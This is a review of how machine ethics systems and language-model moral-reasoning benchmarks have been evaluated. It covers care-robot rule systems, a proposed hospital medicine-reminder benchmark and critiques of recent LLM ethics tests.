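| Abel's learning program, 2016 | Armstrong's analysis, 2015 | A dilemma and a known fault | No |
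| Fuzzy care robot, 2025 | MedEthEx, 2006 | A dilemma | No |

Work on the consequence engine comes closest to building on earlier results, because Dennis and colleagues repeated the scenario of the hole and explained why their results differed from those of the physical robot. Dyoub and Lisi list the study among the few that provide a formal evaluation. However, it was not an independent check, since Winfield took part in both projects. It also did not fix the robot's main failure, because its better results came mainly from the coarse grid. The humanoid robot that followed in 2018 was tested in a new scenario with two destinations, one of them dangerous, so readers cannot tell from its results whether it would have done better than the e-puck with two people in danger.

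The Andersons developed the longest series of related systems. W.D., from 2004, left users to score every duty themselves. MedEthEx learned from experts' cases and had an interface that guided users through entering a new one. In EthEl, an overseer entered details of the medicine and the harm of missing it. GenEth, from 2014, could also derive principles for other kinds of dilemma. These changes improved on known weaknesses. But Tolmeijer and colleagues record tests against experts only for MedEthEx and GenEth, while EthEl had example scenarios, so the evaluations do not show whether EthEl's decisions were better than MedEthEx's advice.

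Matthijs Pontier and Johan Hoorn's medical program, Silicon Coppélia, might also belong in the table. It weighs autonomy, beneficence and non-maleficence, the same three duties as in MedEthEx's dilemma, and experts supplied the standard for its test. MedEthEx's cases would have been a natural choice, but Tolmeijer and colleagues do not say whether Pontier and Hoorn used them. The shared duties do not show that they did, because both teams could have taken the duties from Beauchamp and Childress.

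Abel and colleagues' program is probably the best example of one team repairing a fault that another had found, because it avoids Armstrong's problem in his own dilemma. Another designer could start from a failure in Dyoub and Lisi's program. Their experts expected the robot to consider the long-term consequences of a missed medicine, but it ignored them. Even after Dyoub and Lisi added these consequences, the program's support for trying again later was 0.64 in a case where the experts wanted more than 0.7.

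The reviews probably understate how often teams built on their own work. According to the summaries by Tolmeijer and colleagues, at least ten of the 49 papers follow an earlier paper in the sample that has an author or architecture in common with them. Three of the ten are by the Andersons, and two concern the consequence engine. The real figure is likely to be higher, because the reviewers kept only one paper per author for similar systems. For example, they cite seven publications by Luís Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya on ethical programs written in logic, but the sample includes only one of these, plus a joint paper with another researcher. If a team fixed its program in a second paper, the review could easily have left out the paper that described the fault or the one that described the repair.

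Some of this continuity is still visible despite the rule. The sample includes four papers by the Andersons because the reviewers treated their systems as different.

The selection criteria might also have hidden some work by outsiders, because the reviewers excluded papers that describe a system in less detail than other publications do. If an independent team had only run MedEthEx on a hundred new cases, its paper would probably have been excluded. The review mentions no such study, and the later reviews also found few shared settings or common tests. Reuse between teams was therefore probably rare, but nobody has counted it, and the evidence that it was rare is weaker than the evidence that evaluations were missing.

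### Was there a goal worth building towards?

A more radical explanation is that the field had no worthwhile goal. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, ethicists at Delft, examined researchers' reasons for building artificial moral agents and rejected them all. They do not discuss why results failed to accumulate, but if nobody needs a moral machine, that would help explain why researchers could not say what a better one would do.

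They argue that a machine can work in a morally serious setting without making moral decisions. Their example is Corti, a program that analyses emergency calls for signs of a heart attack in the caller's speech and breathing. Lives depend on it, but it only informs the operator, who decides what to do. If the aim is to prevent harm, they think designers should use ordinary safety features, like the guard on a lawn mower, and call the result a safe robot. They also doubt that programming an ethical theory teaches anyone much about human morality, since people's judgements depend on emotion, circumstances and evolutionary history. They recommend a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, but not on studying them.

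Some of the machine ethicists who replied accept parts of this. In Poulsen and colleagues, Neely calls preventing misuse "a pretty bad reason" for building moral machines, because almost any object can be misused. Poulsen does not think a surgical robot should make ethical decisions, but he believes care robots should, since good care depends on the individual patient. The Andersons reply that some existing autonomous machines already act in ways that matter ethically, and that these machines need ethical principles whether or not anyone calls them moral agents. Ben Byford, who hosts a podcast on machine ethics, adds that people in a self-driving car may be unable to take over in time. Most of the contributors do this kind of research, so their agreement that it has value is not strong evidence by itself. Their examples are more persuasive, because a passenger in a car about to crash may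 lack the time to decide that Corti's operator has.

Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, side with the critics for a different reason. They argue that a machine can choose the means to a goal but not the goal itself, so it is not a moral agent however well it adapts. They also point out that researchers had considered such agents imminent since the mid-2000s but none had appeared fifteen years later, which is true only under their demanding definition, since the reviews list dozens of systems that represent ethical considerations explicitly. If their definition is right, the name "artificial moral agent" is misleading, but researchers can still test which of two robots is better at preventing people from falling into a hole.

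Van Wynsberghe and Robbins write that machines could reason better than humans only if there were some standard of moral truth by which to judge them. The claim that a new machine is better than an old one seems to require such a standard too. In Poulsen and colleagues, Neely answers that people do not wait for ethicists to establish the correct principles before they act, and should not require machines to wait either. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas adds that human rights and democratic law already provide a minimal consensus. Rosas's reply is a good one for comparing machines, because two teams can score their robots on the cases where people agree.

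A field can also make steady progress without an important practical purpose. Few people needed a machine that plays chess, but everyone agreed on what counted as winning, so programmers could play their programs against one another and see which was stronger. Machine ethics lacked an agreed test more than it lacked a good reason to exist. The critics' proposal to build safe robots would supply such a test for some machines, since researchers could count injuries whatever their motives for building the robot. But that test would not cover the case of the fourth glass of wine, where the robot also has to decide how far a person may risk his own health.

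## What evaluation standards were proposed, and have newer systems met them?

Proposals for better evaluation cover how to choose test cases, what designers should publish and build into a machine, and what steps a machine should pass before it is used with the people it is meant for. The newer systems below meet some of these proposals, particularly those on publishing details, but their designers still supplied most of the right answers themselves.

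### Dilemmas or everyday cases

Bjørgen and colleagues argued in *Cake, Death, and Trolleys* (2018) that some ethical dilemmas could serve as benchmarks, and that researchers should keep them in an open repository. Teams could then work on the same version of a dilemma instead of adapting it to their own questions, as three papers did with Cake or Death. Whoever runs the repository would have to specify what the machine knows and which actions it can take, and decide in advance which answers are acceptable.

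That last decision is the main difficulty. Every option in a dilemma has a serious moral drawback, so informed judges will often disagree about which to choose. Some dilemmas still have clearly wrong answers. Judges may never agree which of two drowning strangers a robot should save, but a robot that could have saved one and saves neither has failed. A repository could score such failures and record the other choices without scoring them.

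Tolmeijer and colleagues recommend benchmarks for particular domains instead. Practitioners in a field such as nursing would supply common cases from their work, with answers they agree on. Tolmeijer and colleagues consider collecting these cases just as important as building the machines. They also want designers to discuss a system's ethical theory with its future users, since a machine that nobody accepts is useless. But they note that designers who consult ordinary people must decide whose values to include, how to measure them, and how to combine them. On a ward, for example, designers would have to decide whether relatives have a say, or only patients and staff.

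Success on a domain benchmark may not carry over to other situations. A robot that responds well when a resident refuses medicine may not be able to respond appropriately when a confused resident wants to go for a walk. Tolmeijer and colleagues accept this limitation.

Designers can also end up fitting their systems to any fixed benchmark, even if nobody means to cheat. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a care robot that would each handle 80% of all refusals correctly, and tests them on the same 50 cases. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best one will typically score about 90% by luck. The team will naturally publish that version, but it would score only about 80% on new cases. Keeping some cases secret and replacing them regularly reduces the problem, but makes scores from different years harder to compare.

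### Making machines easier to examine

Tolmeijer and colleagues also recommend that designers publish a complete specification and the code. Ideally, an outsider could download the program, rerun the original tests and then try new ones. But a robot's code may be of little use without the robot, so designers would also have to publish a simulation of the robot or recordings from its sensors.

One proposed standard is that machines should process their input automatically, so that nobody has to turn each case into numbers by hand. This makes a test more realistic but its failures harder to interpret. If a robot ignores a patient who mumbles that she feels faint, it may have misheard her or misjudged how serious fainting is. Testers can separate these faults by running the same case twice, once with a recording of her speech and once with a correct transcript.

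A machine should also explain its decisions, but an explanation can sound convincing without describing what produced the decision. If a robot explains that it called the nurse because the patient had refused insulin, testers can replace the insulin with a vitamin pill and change nothing else. If the robot still calls but gives a different reason, they should not trust its explanations.

Tolmeijer and colleagues propose letting users give feedback on the machine's ethical decisions in a later phase. But users may reward decisions because they are convenient. For example, a tired night nurse could mark every call as unnecessary until the robot stopped calling. A robot that keeps learning from feedback would also need retesting, because it gradually becomes a different system from the one that passed the test.

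Usability also matters for testing. Only about one in five of the reviewed systems had a user interface, and without one, a nurse who cannot code can hardly judge whether a system's advice is good.

### From software to the ward

Nallur recommended simulation as a cheaper check before studies with people. Designers could extend this idea by testing the software first on written cases, then in simulation, then on a robot in a laboratory, and only then with users. Faults found in the early stages are easy to fix and hurt nobody.

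Success at one stage of this path may be only weak evidence of success at the next. The rescue robot's design, for example, did much better in the grid model than on a physical robot. Designers should therefore use each stage to find faults and repeat the important tests at the next one.

Tolmeijer and colleagues also suggest a stage between the laboratory and full autonomy, in which a machine supports a human decision by summarising the facts, interpreting them, listing the possible actions or recommending one. A care robot could start by recommending actions to a nurse, who would decide. This is safer if the nurse considers each recommendation, but a nurse with 20 patients may soon approve them without checking them.

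### A benchmark for a medicine-reminder robot

Suppose four hospitals want to compare robots that remind patients to take their medicine. When a patient refuses, a robot can accept the refusal, remind her later or call a nurse.

Nurses on several wards record every refusal for a month, and an organisation that builds no robots draws 300 of these refusals at random. Nurses, pharmacists and former patients then write another 100 cases about rare emergencies, which a month of records could easily miss. The robots' designers write none of the cases. Each case comes in two forms. One gives the patient's words and medical chart, and the other lists the facts for programs that cannot read the chart. Two people prepare each list independently so that the organisers can see where their descriptions of the patient differ.

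A panel of 20 people, including nurses, doctors, ethicists and former patients from different hospitals, judges the cases. Each member first chooses an action alone and names the fact that decided the choice. The members then discuss the case and may change their votes. The organisers keep the votes from both rounds because a confident doctor may have persuaded the others. A case counts towards the score if at least 18 members agree. For the other cases, the organisers publish the votes and report what each robot did, without calling it right or wrong.

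Evaluators can check the robot's explanations against the facts that members named. If 17 members wrote that the patient's confusion was decisive, but the robot explains its decision by the time of day, it reached the right answer, but probably for the wrong reason.

Developers receive the cases from two hospitals, along with all the votes. The organisers hold back the cases from the other two, so the robots face unfamiliar patients and routines, and add variations, such as the same refusal at three in the morning or a patient who says "later" instead of "no". A team may submit one version a year and learns its scores and types of error, but not the hidden cases. Each year the organisers publish a quarter of the hidden cases and replace them.

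To interpret a score, the organisers need to know how well very simple systems would do. These baselines should include a robot that always calls the nurse, one that never does, and one that calls only if the refused medicine is on a short list of critical drugs. The organisers should also test an earlier system, such as Dyoub and Lisi's risk rules, which a programmer could copy in a few minutes because the paper prints all nine combinations of severity and mental condition. A nurse who did not serve on the panel can provide a human comparison.

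Here is what the results might look like for 150 hidden cases on which the panel agreed, 30 of which require a call:

| System | Necessary calls made | Needless calls | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never calls | 0 of 30 | 0 of 120 | 80% |
| Always calls | 30 of 30 | 120 of 120 | 20% |
| List of critical drugs | 27 of 30 | 12 of 120 | 90% |
| New robot | 24 of 30 | 3 of 120 | 94% |
| Nurse from outside the panel | 29 of 30 | 4 of 120 | 97% |

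The new robot has a higher overall score than the list of drugs, but it misses six emergencies where the list misses three. A hospital might reasonably prefer the list, since a needless call takes a few minutes of a nurse's time and a missed emergency could kill a patient. Three extra misses out of 30 could be chance, so the organisers would want to test more emergencies before drawing a firm conclusion. The overall score can also be very misleading, since a robot that never calls anyone gets 80%.

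If each member spends three minutes on each of the 400 cases, the panel will need 400 hours in total before any discussion. The organisers could save time by having everyone judge the emergencies and splitting the routine refusals among smaller panels, but the results would be somewhat less reliable.

Even an excellent score would measure only how the robot handles recorded and invented refusals. Before a robot acted alone, it should spend some weeks on a ward recording what it would have done while the nurses made the decisions. The hospital could then compare the robot's choices with the nurses', and later check whether patients missed fewer important doses with the robot than without it.

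### A rehabilitation robot with nine rules

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes SLEEC@run.time, a system for a care robot. SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural, the concerns its rules are meant to cover. The imagined robot works in a rehabilitation centre, where it helps patients with diabetes keep to their exercises and diet.

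One part of the system monitors conditions such as whether a patient is asleep. A second uses the rules to determine what the robot must do under these conditions. A third turns those requirements into tasks, which override the robot's existing plans. Because the rules are separate from the robot's ordinary software, people can change them without rewriting that software, even while the robot is running.

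Each of the nine rules has a default response, and seven also have at least one exception. At mealtimes, for example, the robot reminds a patient who is not ready to eat. If she is asleep, it gently wakes her, and alerts a nurse if it has not woken her within five minutes. If she is in REM sleep, when most dreaming occurs, it lets her sleep and informs a nurse. If she is at risk of dangerously low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia), it alerts a nurse.

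A reader would probably assume that the risk of hypoglycaemia always brings a nurse. But the program applies an exception only if all the earlier exceptions to the same rule also apply:

| Patient who is not ready to eat | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Awake, at risk of hypoglycaemia | Remind her to eat |
| Asleep but not in REM sleep, at risk | Try to wake her, and alert a nurse if this fails within five minutes |
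| In REM sleep, not at risk | Let her sleep and inform a nurse |
| In REM sleep, at risk | Alert a nurse |

Two sleeping patients in the same danger therefore get different responses because of their stage of sleep. De Sanctis and colleagues defend this kind of ordering in another rule, about exercise, where the robot considers physical problems only after trying encouragement. They write that this avoids needless interruptions and that the robot's ordinary software should deal with severe problems. It is harder to see why a sleeping patient's risk of hypoglycaemia should matter less outside REM sleep.

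The evaluation used 750 test cases with random combinations of conditions, and the system produced the expected response every time. But the expected responses came from the system's own rules, so waiting up to five minutes before alerting a nurse about the second patient in the table would count as correct. The result is good evidence that the program follows its rules, which is useful because it would be easy to mistranslate a rule with two or three exceptions. It supports the claim that the system effectively enforces ethical principles only if the rules are right.

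De Sanctis and colleagues relied on interviews with four experts to evaluate their rules. All four were academics in computing-related fields who had published on SLEEC rules. They found the rules generally correct and suggested clearer wording, extra ethical principles and a new rule for patients who complain of being tired. They disagreed about a case in which the robot withholds medical data because the patient has not consented. Two thought the robot was protecting her autonomy, while another thought it was merely meeting a legal requirement. De Sanctis and colleagues adopted the second view, but they published all four transcripts and the successive versions of the rules, so readers can check how they handled the disagreement.

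These experts were well placed to judge whether the rules were clear and consistently labelled. A diabetes nurse would be a better judge of whether to let a patient sleep through a meal, and might well have noticed the problem with the second patient. The authors recruited a convenience sample of experts and acknowledge that the rules may be incomplete.

The system responded quickly to changes in conditions, taking 76.1 milliseconds on average and no more than 93 milliseconds in 99% of cases. A small wheeled robot stood in for the care robot in these tests, while a separate computer ran most of the software. The test program supplied the conditions directly, so these figures leave out the time a real robot would need to recognise that someone is asleep, and any mistakes it would make in doing so.

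De Sanctis and colleagues also generated 110 artificial sets of rules to test how the system performs with more rules. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses takes about four times as long. This should rarely matter in practice. Evaluating a set about as large as the 39-rule set that other researchers wrote for a car took about 15 milliseconds.

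Finally, they put the system on ARI, a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics, and tried the exercise rule. The robot displayed an exercise and asked the user how to continue, as the rule required. The prototype could not yet handle time limits, so it could not apply the rule's one-minute rest before the next exercise. They demonstrated only this rule on the robot and report no trial with patients.

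### Choosing test cases automatically

In *SEED-SET*, Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026) address how to find revealing test cases when each test takes substantial resources. They argue that fixed benchmarks need constant revision because autonomous systems gain new abilities and people's standards change.

Their method builds two statistical models. One predicts the measurable results of a scenario, such as how much damage a fire will cause. The other predicts how a stakeholder would value those results, based on her choices between pairs of outcomes. Both models also estimate how uncertain their predictions are. The method then picks new scenarios that should reduce this uncertainty or that the stakeholder is likely to rate highly.

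In a study by Parashar and colleagues, the scenarios were different ways to place small power sources on an electricity network. The researchers measured how evenly the network distributed voltage, what it cost, how well it served neglected areas, and how well it kept up its voltage. They used the language model GPT-4o in place of a human stakeholder, telling it to prioritize neglected areas first and cost second, and had it choose between outcomes.

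They then scored the results with their own formula, which subtracts half the cost score from the score for serving neglected areas. For example, a network that scores 0.8 for service and 0.4 for cost gets a total of 0.6, so it ranks above one that scores 0.9 for service and 0.8 for cost, which gets 0.5. The formula leaves out the other two measurements, which GPT-4o was also told to ignore.

Parashar and colleagues compared their method with random selection and several other ways to choose scenarios, which is more comparison than most machine ethics papers include. They report that it produced up to twice as many optimal test cases as these baselines and covered the possible scenarios 1.25 times as well. The advantage was clearest on large problems. On a small electricity network, a simpler method with a single model also did fairly well, but failed on a larger one.

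These figures show that the method efficiently finds scenarios that match a given description. Whether those scenarios are ethically important depends on the description. In the electricity study, the method searched for networks that the stakeholder would like, which helps a designer more than a tester. In another study, of a firefighting drone, it searched for scenarios with heavy chemical damage and a high risk of the fire spreading. That is closer to a search for failures, because a tester wants to know when the drone does the most harm.

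Parashar and colleagues used no human subjects, though they also applied the method to an existing data set on how people choose to travel. They found that changing GPT-4o's instructions or using a different language model made little difference to the results. This suggests that the model is consistent as a substitute for human judges, but its judgments could still differ from those of the people who live in a neglected area.

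For the medicine-reminder benchmark, a method like this could suggest variations the panel had not thought of. But it should not replace the random sample, and if it selected different cases for each robot, the hospitals could not compare the robots' scores.

### Checking a care robot with fuzzy logic

Dyoub and Lisi's care robot, which has to respond when a patient refuses her medicine, uses *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. An illness can be "severe" to a degree of 0.9, for example. Each rule also has a certainty, a number for how confident the experts are in it.

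Dyoub and Lisi found the robot's faults by comparing its rules with a *validation referent*, a written model of what domain experts expect. They then added the long-term consequences the robot had ignored and checked for two results the experts had specified, and the robot passed one of the two checks.

In the check that the robot failed, the illness is of medium severity to a degree of 0.9, the patient's mental condition is good to a degree of 0.8, and the long-term consequences are medium to a degree of 0.8. The program multiplies the lower of the first two values, 0.8, by the risk rule's certainty, also 0.8, to get 0.64 for low risk. It then takes the lower of this result and the 0.8 for consequences, so its support for trying again later is 0.64, but the experts wanted more than 0.7.

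According to the paper's method, the program should also multiply this result by the certainty of the second rule, 0.8, which lowers the support to 0.51. Even if every input had the maximum value of 1, the two certainties would limit the support to 0.64, so no patient could reach 0.7 by this route. The experts' model includes the same certainties, so their rules cannot produce the result they asked for.

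This discovery is useful because it shows that a written standard also needs checking. Raising both certainties to 0.85 would give a maximum of 0.72 and make the target attainable, though only for inputs close to 1. But the comparison was small, and the experts' model contains the same three risk rules as the robot's, with the same certainties, so the comparison would not reveal errors in those rules. Dyoub and Lisi had programmed only the part that calculates risk and were still working on the rest.

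*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) applies fuzzy logic to a SLEEC rule about a nursing-home resident who asks a robot to open her curtains. The robot should open them if she is dressed. If she is undressed, it should refuse unless she is highly distressed. The robot estimates her distress from her age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. In the paper's example, the estimate is 0.635, just above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains.

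They chose the example themselves, left out the arithmetic, and did not try the method on a robot or with residents. To decide whether the resident is dressed, the robot adds up scores for her clothes and compares the total with a threshold of 0.8. In their example, a T-shirt scores 0.4 and trousers score 0.5, so someone wearing both scores 0.9 and should count as dressed. But if a programmer follows the printed steps literally, the procedure can stop before it has counted both garments and conclude that she is undressed, an error that a few simple tests might have caught.

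The original rule also had the robot tell an undressed resident why it would not open the curtains. Assadi and Inverardi's version omits this, so if the robot refused a resident's request, it would not explain why.

### How the newer work compares

| Proposal | SLEEC@run.time | SEED-SET | Fuzzy care robot | Curtain robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners agree on cases and answers | No, SLEEC researchers reviewed the rules | No, GPT-4o stood in for stakeholders | Partly, experts supplied a reference model | No |
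| Hidden test cases | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Baselines | None | Random selection and other search methods | None | None |
| Published details | Code, data and interviews | Settings and sample instructions | All the rules | The procedure, but only a sample of the distress rules |
| Automatic input | Simulated in the main tests | Taken from simulations | Two ratings from 0 to 10 | Proposed but not tried |
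| Explanations | Required by some rules | Does not apply | None | Omitted from the original rule |
| User feedback on decisions | None reported | Does not apply | None | None |
| Furthest stage reached | One rule on a real robot | Simulation | Software for calculating risk | Worked example |

None of the four projects reports a trial with the people its system is meant to serve. But four papers are too few to show a trend, especially because Paola Inverardi co-wrote two of them, both about SLEEC rules. To find out whether evaluation has improved since 2018, someone would have to repeat the search by Tolmeijer and colleagues for the later years and classify the results the same way.

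## Have tests of language models' moral reasoning avoided the same faults?

Dyoub and Lisi's care robot needs someone to supply two numbers for every patient. A language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to continue a passage or answer a question, accepts a case in ordinary words. A tester can send the same sentence, such as "Mrs. Jones says she'll take her insulin later", to different companies' models. This avoids one of the main obstacles to comparing older systems, and researchers now run thousands of cases on many models. But most of the cases are still invented, and most tests score a model's answers about a case rather than its actions.

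Dan Hendrycks and co-authors published *ETHICS*, one of the early large collections, in 2021. It scores models against the judgements of crowd workers. Later projects gave one set of questions to many models. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, for example, used dilemmas about self-driving cars to compare OpenAI's models, from GPT-3.5 to o1, with models from Google and others. This would have been impossible with W.D. and SIROCCO, because neither could process the other's cases.

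### What 69 papers tested

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. The conference version of the review came out in March 2026, and *NoRA* (2026) cites an extended version from December 2025. Flynn (2026), in *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe*, dates the review to 2024, which cannot be right because the reviewers searched between March and July 2025.

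The reviewers searched three academic databases and used two AI research tools to look for papers they had missed. Two people screened the results with help from Claude and ChatGPT, and the team read the full texts to confirm that each paper belonged. They then followed citations backwards and forwards until they found no new papers. Two of the 69 papers date from 2020 and 34 from 2024, a much faster pace than in the older field.

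Snoswell and colleagues included only papers with an experiment, so their review cannot show whether untested work has become rarer. It does show what kind of tests researchers run:

| What the evaluation does | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for verdicts on cases | 68 | 99% |
| Uses a fixed set of cases | 66 | 96% |
| Compares verdicts with a reference answer | 52 | 75% |
| Uses artificial dilemmas | 37 | 54% |
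| Asks the model for its reasons | 33 | 48% |
| Checks consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 | 41% |
| Grades the quality of the reasoning | 27 | 39% |
| Uses cases found in the real world | 14 | 20% |
| Tests whether users can steer the model towards a different moral outlook | 13 | 19% |
| Tests whether the model knows when it needs more information | 3 | 4% |

The smallest data set has eight cases in medical ethics, and the largest has over 97,000 variants of the trolley problem. A large data set does not by itself make a test informative, for the same reason that a perfect score on hand-picked scenarios proves little about how a system would perform on a hospital ward. Once researchers publish a fixed set of cases, a company may train its next model on them, and the model can then repeat answers from its training data. This problem hardly affected older systems.

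The material has improved in other ways. According to the reviewers, early papers used simple cases without moral conflict and paid little attention to wording, while most papers since 2024 have corrected both faults. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about how closely models agree with people do not hold. A program like W.D. did not have this weakness, because it computed the same sum whatever the options were called.

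### Cases that point out what matters

The reviewers mainly complain that almost all the papers use prepackaged cases, whose descriptions already pick out the morally relevant facts. They found only one possible exception, *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks et al., 2021), which gives the model a raw stream of information. Snoswell and colleagues compare the usual practice to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%.

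Suppose a test case reads "A confused patient refuses her insulin." Its writer has already picked out the confusion and the drug as important, and has left out the weather, the television and the other 19 patients. On a real ward, the model might be given an hour of conversation in which the patient asks twice what day it is. If it does not detect her confusion from that, its ability to answer questions about confused patients will not help her.

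One experiment suggests that the difference is large. *Discerning What Matters* tested models first on ready-made cases, then on new ones that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that in the first part models generally did better than non-experts, and that GPT-4o scored significantly higher on four of five dimensions. But the lab regards the second part as the most striking evidence that such results "dissolve under closer scrutiny". The experiment does not independently support the review, because Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar worked on both.

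They recommend testing models on unfiltered records of what software agents see and do, rather than on excerpts of the few minutes in which something important happens. This would be a much better test of whether a model notices a moral problem, but scoring it would take a lot of work. Someone would have to go through the ward's records and mark the moments that matter, and two nurses might disagree about which ones do.

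### Reasons as well as verdicts

In nearly half of the 69 papers, researchers asked models for their reasons, and in 27 they graded those reasons. This is an improvement on tests of systems that could not explain their output. But Snoswell and colleagues found no paper that checked whether a model's stated reasons had led to its verdict. A model might recommend calling the doctor because similar stories in its training data usually end that way, and then justify the recommendation with a persuasive paragraph about the patient's autonomy.

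They also want researchers to stop treating one verdict as correct when reasonable people disagree. A model should instead avoid clearly unreasonable verdicts, justify its answers, treat similar cases alike, and make only the kind of mistake a reasonable agent would make. This is sensible, but someone would still have to decide which verdicts are unreasonable. The review is also unclear about how much of this researchers have already done. It counts ten papers that assess whether verdicts fall within acceptable limits, but later describes that question as untouched.

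*MoReBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, grades reasons in more detail. It has 1,000 moral scenarios, each with a list of points that a good analysis should cover. A language model judges which of these points an answer includes.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that models do badly on this test partly because of how it works. No one answer mentions everything relevant, so they gave models the task that the human experts had done, writing the list of points for a case:

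| Model | Experts' points covered in an ordinary answer | Experts' points covered in the model's own list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that even small models know most of what matters morally. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at writing lists and much worse at answering, so the new task hardly separates weak models from strong ones. A long list of common concerns, such as harm, consent and honesty, might match many of the experts' points in almost any dilemma. A care robot would have to pick the two or three concerns that should decide the case, which is harder.

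They also counted the points that appeared in only one side's lists. The models' lists contained 2.26 times as many of these as the experts' lists. The ratio was highest for GPT-5.4, at 4.44, but GPT-5.4 also judged this comparison and may have favoured its own style.

Zhu and Lazar's most useful finding is that 44% of the experts' points in *MoReBench*'s answer key were not general, although its own instructions call for general points. Rewriting those points raised the models' scores by 18.4 percentage points on average, so a reader of the original scores could easily have blamed the models for faults in the key. Zhu and Lazar could find the problem because Chiu and colleagues had made half of the scenarios and their lists of points public.

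### Moral values and moral norms

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from August with the subtitle "Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture", object that many tests measure the wrong thing. They separate two problems:

- The *moral value problem* is to predict how a given population would judge a question. If 70% of relatives would approve of hiding heart medicine in a patient's food and 30% would not, a model solves it by giving those proportions.
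- The *moral norm problem* is to take a question and an ethical theory, and produce a verdict with a justification that follows validly from the theory's principles and the relevant facts. A model solves it if, for instance, it shows correctly why double effect forbids or permits hiding the medicine.

A model might predict exactly what relatives think without being able to apply any principle, or it might apply double effect perfectly and reach a verdict that most relatives reject.

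They object that researchers use tests of values as proxies for tests of norms. Researchers usually use a questionnaire based on Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people care about, including harm, fairness, loyalty and authority. But caring about harm does not settle what to do. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant would both score highly for concern about harm, yet the utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone, while the follower of Kant refuses to use a person merely as a means, however much harm that would prevent.

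Kierans and colleagues' main example is the *LLM Ethics Benchmark*, by Junfeng Jiao and colleagues. It defines moral reasoning as weighing considerations and applying principles to reach justified conclusions, but its scores depend on patterns from Moral Foundations Theory. A good score therefore doesn't show that a model can reason this way. Loreggia's experiment with pairs of diagrams had a similar problem.

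To show how the field divides, Kierans and colleagues classify nine representative benchmarks:

| Group | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Human values and judgements | Moral Machine; *ETHICS*; a study using two Moral Foundations questionnaires; *LLM Ethics Benchmark* |
| Ethical theories and reasoning | Rules linked to theories, by Rao and colleagues; direct application of theories, by Zhou and colleagues; *MoralLens*; *MoReBench*; *PhilosophyBench* |

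They write that existing benchmarks cluster heavily around values, but five of their nine examples are in the other group, and nine hand-picked examples could not establish the proportions anyway. The count by Snoswell and colleagues gives the claim some support, since 52 of 69 papers compared verdicts with a reference answer. However, an expert's reference answer may rest on norms. The classification is also debatable, because Kierans and colleagues put *ETHICS* with the tests of human values, while Zhong and colleagues put it under both headings.

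The distinction is still useful, as long as no one treats the norm problem as the whole of ethics. The smart home arguably solved the norm problem and still left its residents in the dark.

Kierans and colleagues recommend that experts write shared descriptions of what each moral theory requires, and that testers report separate scores for values and norms, and for reasoning and verdicts. Each benchmark for norms now uses its own version of the theories, so a model could do well on one version of consequentialism and badly on another without anyone knowing why. They add that new benchmarks do not build on earlier ones, a problem that older machine ethics also had.

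### Performance and competence

Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and co-authors from several universities published a roadmap for better tests in *Nature* in February 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of one co-author's university, they distinguish *moral performance*, which is giving appropriate answers, from *moral competence*, which is basing those answers on morally relevant considerations. Studies in which lay people preferred a model's answers to a human's show only moral performance.

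They describe three main difficulties. A model may imitate moral reasoning without doing any, which they call the facsimile problem, according to OKDIARIO's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*. Moral questions also depend on many features at once, and standards differ between cultures.

Haas and co-authors propose detecting imitation with unusual cases that are unlikely to be in a model's training data. In one, a father donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The case uses words common in discussions of incest but raises different moral considerations, so a model that condemns the donation as incest is probably responding to the words.

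Testers would address the second difficulty by changing one detail at a time. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but acceptable when planning a surprise party, so adding the party should affect the verdict, while moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday should not. Testers don't have to agree about the hardest cases, only about which details could matter. The same method exposed the smart home's fault.

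The roadmap contains no comparable test for differences between cultures, and suggests an international effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures. Joshua May, the philosopher whose university reported on the paper, does not believe that current models are morally competent. Haas and co-authors' argument gives him little basis for confidence either way, because they hold that the tests needed to settle the question do not yet exist.

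### Playing an android in a video game

In *ABHBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what models choose when they have a part in the story. The researchers used *Detroit: Become Human*, a 2018 video game in which the player controls human-looking robots called androids. One android looks after an abused child, another leads a movement for android liberation, and a third hunts androids that have stopped obeying.

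The researchers recorded all 680 possible branches of six chapters of the game. The model receives screenshots and dialogue, keeps its own notes, and picks from a menu whenever the story reaches a decision. Thirty of the decisions count towards the moral scores. Three of the researchers rated each option on three dimensions taken from Asimov's laws: not harming humans, obeying them, and protecting oneself.

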